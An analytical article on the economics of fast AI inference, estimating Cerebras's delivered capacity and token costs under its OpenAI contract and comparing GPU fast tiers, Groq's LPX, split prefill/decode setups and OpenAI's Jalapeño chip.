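Cerebras has had difficulty finding data-center space. In June, its stock fell 10% after it reported that the shortage was reducing its margins, according to Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*. By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, as The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* reports. That would cover the 500 megawatts due to OpenAI by then, but Cerebras must also serve its other cloud customers from the same space.

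Cerebras's revenue is a better indication of how many machines are working than the space it has under contract. The company took in $210.8 million in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell. Prior puts OpenAI's share of total revenue at 34%, or about $72 million.

At $20 billion for 750 megawatts over three or four years, Cerebras earns $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, OpenAI's $72 million would pay for an average of 32 to 43 megawatts during the quarter. If all of the $36.4 million subtracted for warrants belonged to OpenAI, adding it back would raise the range to 49 to 65 megawatts. The estimate is rough because the price may differ between stages and the revenue may include reimbursed data-center costs, but it suggests that OpenAI was using far less than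 250 megawatts by the end of September.

Cerebras forecasts fourth-quarter core revenue, its own adjusted measure, of $310 million to $330 million, up from $230.9 million in the third quarter, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Even if OpenAI accounted for the whole increase, that would add only about 35 to 60 megawatts on average. Machines that start up in late December would add little to fourth-quarter revenue, so Cerebras could still reach 250 megawatts by the end of the year, but it would have to start up a lot of capacity in December.

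Growth has also lowered Cerebras's profitability. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was 39% in 2025 and 20% in the third quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected almost 36%. Part of the drop comes from counting reimbursed data-center costs as revenue, which lowers the margin without reducing profit. If Cerebras charges $100 for capacity that costs it $60, the margin is 40%. If the customer also reimburses $50 of data-center costs, revenue rises to $150 but profit stays at $40, so the margin drops to 27%. Warrants lower the margin further. But Cerebras is also spending extra cash to get capacity running quickly, which reduces its profit as well as its margin.

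### Cost per token

OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs provide the most cost-effective tokens for broad use. The contract allows an estimate of what tokens from Cerebras wafers cost.

A $670,000 CS-3 costs between $19 and $25 an hour when spread over three or four years. Chieng's example assumes one request per wafer and 1,000 tokens per second for each request, so a wafer contributes 3.6 million tokens an hour. Since OpenAI pays for idle machines too, the cost per token depends on how busy it keeps them.

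| Share of capacity in use | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 to $7 |
| 50% | $11 to $14 |
| 25% | $21 to $28 |

The true figure could be higher because the table ignores the time the wafers spend processing long prompts. It could also be lower, since Cerebras can put more requests into the pipeline than in this example, and the shares give OpenAI some of its money back. Smaller models need fewer wafers and cost less per token.

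The table shows why OpenAI would be careful about who uses the wafers. Demand from programmers falls at night and on weekends, and a GPU operator can fill those hours with cheap batch work. OpenAI could do the same with the wafers, but it would be using expensive fast tokens for jobs that don't need the speed.

Cerebras bases its cost argument mostly on electricity. It says in its prospectus that power is the largest operating expense in AI computing, and that moving a bit of data on the wafer takes a fraction of the energy needed to move it between GPUs. The second claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the wafer uses less energy per token, because GPUs can spread their energy use over a large batch.

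Energy is also a small part of what OpenAI pays. A wafer that draws 25 kilowatts and produces 1,000 tokens per second uses 25 joules per token, or about 7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 70 cents, out of a total of $5 to $7. Halving the energy would lower the total by about 5%.

Tokens per watt matter to OpenAI because it has bought a fixed number of megawatts. If the CS-4 delivered ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, the upper end of what Cerebras advertises, OpenAI could get up to ten times as many tokens from the same contract. If Xie, Shan and Chu are right that performance per watt has hardly improved, OpenAI gets about the same number, but faster.

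### When speed is worth paying for

For a user, the question is whether the time saved is worth more than the extra price. The November figures for gpt-oss-120b give an example. Cerebras charged $0.76 per task and took 0.9 minutes, while Azure charged $0.35 and took 3.8 minutes:

($0.76 − $0.35) ÷ (3.8 − 0.9 minutes) ≈ $0.14 per minute, or $8.50 per hour

The faster service is worth its price for anyone who has to wait and whose time is worth more than $8.50 an hour. For a programmer who costs an employer $60 an hour, it would save $2.90 worth of time for 41 cents.

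If the programmer can spend 90% of the wait on other useful work, the faster service pays off only when their time is worth more than $85 an hour. This is probably why OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast first to companies whose customers or engineers are waiting for the answer.

The same approach gives a rough limit on what OpenAI could charge for Ultrafast. The split estimated from Cerebras's GDPval test implies that a task that takes 100 minutes on Standard would take 47 in Fast mode and 18 on Ultrafast. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour and who waits throughout, the 29 minutes saved over Fast mode are worth $29. Few tasks of that length would use enough tokens to cost OpenAI more than it could charge.

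Subscribers on a flat monthly plan don't make this calculation, because each additional fast answer costs them nothing. They would choose the faster chip every time, and OpenAI would pay for it. Usage caps, like those OpenAI set for Codex-Spark, are one way to limit that expense.

### What each company stands to lose

Cerebras depends on OpenAI much more than OpenAI depends on Cerebras. Claw Times puts Cerebras's undelivered contracted work at $24.6 billion, most of which must come from the OpenAI agreement. Analysts expect Cerebras's revenue to reach about $3 billion in 2027, three times its 2026 level. If Cerebras delivers on schedule, OpenAI would have an average of 375 megawatts of capacity that year and pay $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion for it. Even a short delay could therefore make Cerebras miss that forecast, unless other customers buy much more.

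Cerebras doesn't have years of profits to fall back on either. SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) reported that the company made $87.9 million in 2025, after losing $485 million the year before. But the profit came from a one-time accounting gain of $363 million on an old financing contract, and the business itself lost $146 million.

The contract is large but affordable for OpenAI. Once all 750 megawatts are running, it would cost $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, or 10% to 13% of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue as of November. But that revenue has been flat since September, and OpenAI has much larger commitments to other companies, such as Oracle. If it had to cut spending, the most expensive tokens would be an obvious place to start, particularly now that it sells an Ultrafast service that runs on GPUs.

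Under the contract, OpenAI has to pay for whatever Cerebras delivers on time, so it can't simply cut back. In practice, Cerebras might agree to a slower schedule or a lower price, because a small supplier has little to gain from a legal fight with the customer it depends on. Cerebras could offer the unwanted capacity to other AI companies, but its agreement with OpenAI rules out some of the most likely buyers.

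## Other ways OpenAI could get faster responses

When OpenAI signed with Cerebras in December 2025, it could also have run its existing GPUs in a faster way or tried to buy from Groq. During 2026 it gained more options, including a chip of its own that comes close to the speed of Cerebras's wafer-scale chip.

### Faster service on GPUs

An operator can speed up a GPU service without new hardware by putting fewer users in each batch and splitting the model over more GPUs, at a higher cost per token.

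Anthropic began selling a faster tier of Claude Opus 4.6, called fast mode, on 7 February 2026. Willison (2026) reported that it ran about 2.5 times faster and cost six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens. The price rose to $225 for prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Smaller batches are the most likely method, but Anthropic doesn't name the chips behind fast mode, and Claude also runs on Google's chips.

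The prices give a rough idea of how much smaller the batches are. A machine's total output is its number of users multiplied by the speed each one gets. Suppose a token costs six times as much because the machine produces a sixth as many. If each user also gets 2.5 times the speed, the machine can serve only a fifteenth as many users:

(1 ÷ 6) ÷ 2.5 = 1 ÷ 15

OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol gives the same 2.5-fold speedup at twice the price. By the same reasoning, it would cut the number of users to a fifth. These are loose estimates because prices also reflect demand and profit. Better software also helps. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the programs that run on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

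Fast tiers have become much cheaper. By late 2026, Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for fast mode on Claude Opus 5.5, about a quarter of the February price for Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic says fast mode mainly increases output speed and does less to reduce the time to first token. Fast and standard requests also use separate caches, so a customer who first switches to fast mode in the middle of a 500,000-token conversation pays about $4 with Opus 5.5 to process the whole conversation again.

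GPUs become very inefficient near their top speed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) includes results for Nvidia's GB300 running the open model DeepSeek R1. With many users, the GB300 processed 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt of rated chip power, counting both prompts and output. At its highest speed per user, 169 tokens per second, it processed 118 per kilowatt, or 1% as many. The tests left out speculative decoding, so a commercial service could do better in both cases. ServeTheHome reports that the total output of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs can also drop steeply when an operator pushes for more speed per user.

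A tier like Fast mode would have been the easiest choice for OpenAI in January 2026, because it needs no new supplier and the same GPUs can return to cheap batch work at night. But even with a 2.5-fold speedup, a programmer still waits minutes for a long task. OpenAI has since reached up to eight times the Standard speed on GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, so part of the limit was in the software.

### Groq's many small chips

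Groq, like Cerebras, keeps the weights in SRAM, but spreads them across hundreds of chips of ordinary size. Nvidia sells the current version as the Groq 3 LPU and lists 500 MB of SRAM and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each chip. A full rack, the Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 chips, with 128 GB of memory and 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth. Cerebras's CS-4 rack has about the same amount of memory and three times the bandwidth.

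The chips can split the work of a single layer, which wafers can't do efficiently, but they must then exchange partial results quickly. In most systems, one chip sends a request for the data, another signals that it is ready, and the message may have to wait for a busy link. With only one or a few users, the messages are so small that these steps can take longer than sending the data.

Groq avoids most of the preparation by planning every message in advance. Each calculation takes a predictable amount of time, so the compiler can schedule before the program starts which chip will send what, over which link and in which clock cycle. Chips also send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is finished, while they calculate the next one.

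NVIDIA reports that in August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, using prompts of 100,000 tokens. With prompts of 10,000 tokens the speed was almost the same, at 3,382, so long conversations barely slow the system. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds, but a full rack could read all of Gemma's weights in under 2 microseconds, even at 16 bits each. Nearly all the time therefore goes to something other than reading the weights, as it does on the wafer.

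Nvidia says this is four times faster than the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the test used a private, prerelease system, while the competitors' numbers came from live public services. The tested model is also small, and Nvidia has shown only a projection for a model with 2 trillion parameters.

Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, estimates that a 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000 Groq chips or 23 Cerebras wafers. Both numbers match the memory needed for the weights alone at 4 bits each, with no space for the KV cache. Burke argues that connecting 2,000 chips brings back the delays the design was meant to avoid. The Gemma result shows that Groq can keep delays short for a small model, but 2,000 chips would fill eight racks, and messages between racks travel farther.

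### Nvidia's deal with Groq

OpenAI was still in talks with Groq when Nvidia made its own deal with the company, formally a license. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported on 24 December that Nvidia had paid to use Groq's technology and that some of Groq's executives would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive.

Nvidia's accounts make the deal look more like a purchase. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $17 billion total is less than the $20 billion in press reports. Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of it as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which companies normally record when they take over a business. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026)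 wrote to Nvidia in March that the deal appeared structured to evade antitrust scrutiny.

The license is not exclusive, so OpenAI could in theory license the same designs. But Reuters reports that Nvidia hired away Groq's chip designers and that Groq now concentrates on cloud software. Groq has since announced that it will deploy Nvidia's LPX racks. OpenAI can therefore still get Groq's technology, but from Nvidia, the supplier it reportedly wanted to depend on less. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, has said that Nvidia "didn't want to lose the fast inference business at OpenAI." He has an interest in telling the story this way, though his account is consistent with Nvidia having approached Cerebras about an acquisition.

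Nvidia also changed its plans. It had been working on a prefill rack called CPX, but StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* suggests that this became the LPX, which speeds up decode instead. Nvidia announced the LPX in March 2026 and said on 24 August that it was in full production. If OpenAI had waited for the LPX, the first machines would have arrived at least seven months after the Cerebras announcement.

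### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its Rubin GPUs and describes three ways to divide the work. In the simplest, the GPUs do the prefill and the Groq chips do all the decode. In the second, the GPUs also keep the KV cache and do the attention step for each token, while the Groq chips run the rest of each layer. In the third, the Groq chips run a small draft model for speculative decoding and the GPUs check its guesses. Nvidia claims the combined system produces up to 35 times as much output per megawatt as its older GB200 racks, at 400 tokens per second per user.

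Cerebras has even more reason to hand prefill to other chips, because its wafers can do little arithmetic for their size. For a request with a 32,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, prefill accounts for 98% of the arithmetic, since every token needs about two operations per weight in either stage. If other chips do prefill, the wafers can spend nearly all of their time on decode. Agents gain less from this because they send mostly the same text at each step, and the service can reuse the cache from the previous step.

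The split also makes the speed steadier. When one machine does both jobs, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress. Cerebras' *Disaggregated inference* compares the arrangement to a restaurant with one team preparing ingredients and another plating.

The prefill chips have to send the finished KV cache to the wafers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the cache for 32,000 tokens is about 10 GB. Each of the four wafers needs only the quarter for its own layers, which it could receive in less than 20 milliseconds. This transfer happens once per request, so even the wafer's narrow links are fast enough.

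On 13 March 2026, Amazon (2026) and Cerebras announced a service of this kind. Amazon's Trainium chips do the prefill, and CS-3s in Amazon's data centers do the decode. Amazon said the service would start within a couple of months, exclusively on Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models. Cerebras promised five times as many high-speed tokens. If the whole gain comes from moving prefill off the wafers, then wafers that do both jobs spend about four fifths of their time on prefill. That share is plausible for long prompts, but the fivefold gain is a projection, because Cerebras was still building the system when it made the promise.

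Burke notes that Cerebras is working on a similar combination with AMD, which also invested in the company in February. A third project, from the cloud company Gimlet, is further along. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that Gimlet already runs GPUs and wafers together for private customers and plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. Gimlet's advertised speed of 3,000 tokens per second is a target.

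OpenAI owns or rents both kinds of machine, so it could do the same. The GPUs would have to be close to the wafers, which are in data centers that Cerebras leases. Sending the 10 GB cache over a 100-gigabit connection would take most of a second, which would use up much of the time that fast decode saves on a short answer.

The bigger objection, which Xie and colleagues also raise, is that the balance between prefill and decode keeps changing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), James Wang, a marketing director at Cerebras, wrote that splitting the two is ideal for "large, stable workloads," but that most customers run a mix. If prompts get longer, requests can queue for prefill while some of the decode machines are idle.

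OpenAI decided against splitting for its own chip partly for this reason. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) explains that OpenAI preferred a single pool of chips in which any chip can take the next request. Moving caches between pools would also use power, take time and add another part that can fail.

### Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip meant for running models rather than training them, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the aim was to combine the throughput of leading AI chips with latency closer to that of the fastest specialized systems. Cerebras's machines fit the second description.

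Jalapeño keeps the weights in HBM, as a GPU does. Each chip has a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice that of a B200 package but less than a thousandth of a wafer's, so most of its speed has to come from shorter delays. On a GPU, a request for data passes through several layers of shared memory, and the delay matters unless the batch is large. In Jalapeño, each group of cores has its own nearby slice of HBM, and a separate network combines their partial results.

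In August, OpenAI published results for three open models. The table shows the highest output speed per user, without speculative decoding. The last column compares total output per kilowatt when each system serves as many users as it can.

| Model | Jalapeño (tokens/s) | Nvidia system (tokens/s) | Speed advantage | Advantage in output per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,459 | 535 (GB200) | 2.7× | 1.9× |
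| DeepSeek R1 | 700 | 169 (GB300) | 4.1× | 1.7× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 694 | 182 (GB300) | 3.8× | 1.5× |

DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. Reading those weights 700 times a second takes 13 terabytes per second, which is less than the bandwidth of a single Jalapeño chip, and OpenAI spread the model over several. The GB300 was even further from its limit. Bandwidth therefore can't explain the difference in speed, which supports Erdil's view that delays between chips are the main obstacle. It also means that a large mixture-of-experts model can reach 700 tokens per second without keeping all of its weights in SRAM.

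Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but relied on OpenAI for the numbers. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens, which are much easier to serve than a coding agent's long sessions. Shan and colleagues also consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison than the older Blackwell chips in the table. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its early results, and about as many per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in that comparison, so Jalapeño may still improve more.

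Two results allow a rough comparison with Cerebras. OpenAI's engineers showed Codex-Spark running on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or 833 tokens per second, while OpenAI reported more than 1,000 for the same model on Cerebras wafers. With gpt-oss-120b, Jalapeño reached 1,459 tokens per second, 79% of the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Cerebras in August. A laboratory demonstration is easier than a public service, but the Jalapeño chips were early samples, and Shan and colleagues expect the next version to deliver about 25% more performance per watt.

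Jalapeño therefore competes directly with Cerebras for fast inference, and OpenAI can also use it for ordinary work in large batches. OpenAI expects Jalapeño to run Ultrafast services as efficiently as existing hardware runs Fast mode. The CS-4 should restore some of Cerebras's speed lead, but it won't make the wafer much better at serving large batches.

Jalapeño does not yet compete with Cerebras. OpenAI plans to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow slowly through 2027, with most of that year's chips produced near the end of the year, and say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. In Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's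 hardware work, listed Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as parts of its supply. Using all four is plausible while OpenAI is short of computing power. The choice between Jalapeño and Cerebras will become harder when OpenAI has to decide whether to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras.

### Smaller and more efficient models

OpenAI can also speed up answers by using a smaller model, as it did with Codex-Spark. This works on any chip. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier, at nearly nine times the speed and 6% of the cost per task. It also cut Luna's price by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens.

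A ninefold speedup is not far below the 14-fold speedup that Cerebras offers for GPT-5.6 Sol. But customers who choose Luna over Sol on the wafers get a weaker model, giving up about a year of progress. OpenAI suggests using both on the same job, with Sol planning and Luna making well-specified changes and running the tests. This works best when the tests would catch Luna's mistakes.

Models can also respond faster by generating fewer tokens. If a model reaches the same answer with half as many hidden tokens, it spends half as long generating them, whether it runs on wafers or GPUs. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models take a more direct path through their work.

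### Which option suits which work

Patel and Singh surveyed AI chips and concluded that no design is best for every kind of work. Companies that sell fast inference mostly agree on when it is worthwhile. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. NVIDIA would run coding assistants and voice on its Groq chips and batch work on GPUs. Cerebras says voice needs replies within a second to feel natural, though a small model on GPUs can reply that quickly if it doesn't reason first.

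| Work | What matters most | Best fit at the end of 2026 | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Starting to speak within about a second | A small model on GPUs, or wafers if the model reasons before speaking | Groq 3 LPX, which is very fast with small models |
| Interactive coding | Total time for many steps that depend on each other | Cerebras wafers, or an Ultrafast service on GPUs | Jalapeño, once OpenAI has enough chips |
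| Long unattended tasks | Cost of the finished task | A strong model on GPUs, in large batches | Jalapeño or Rubin, for more tokens per megawatt |
| Free chat at large scale | Cost per token | A small model on GPUs, in large batches | Still smaller models of the same quality, on whichever chip is cheapest |
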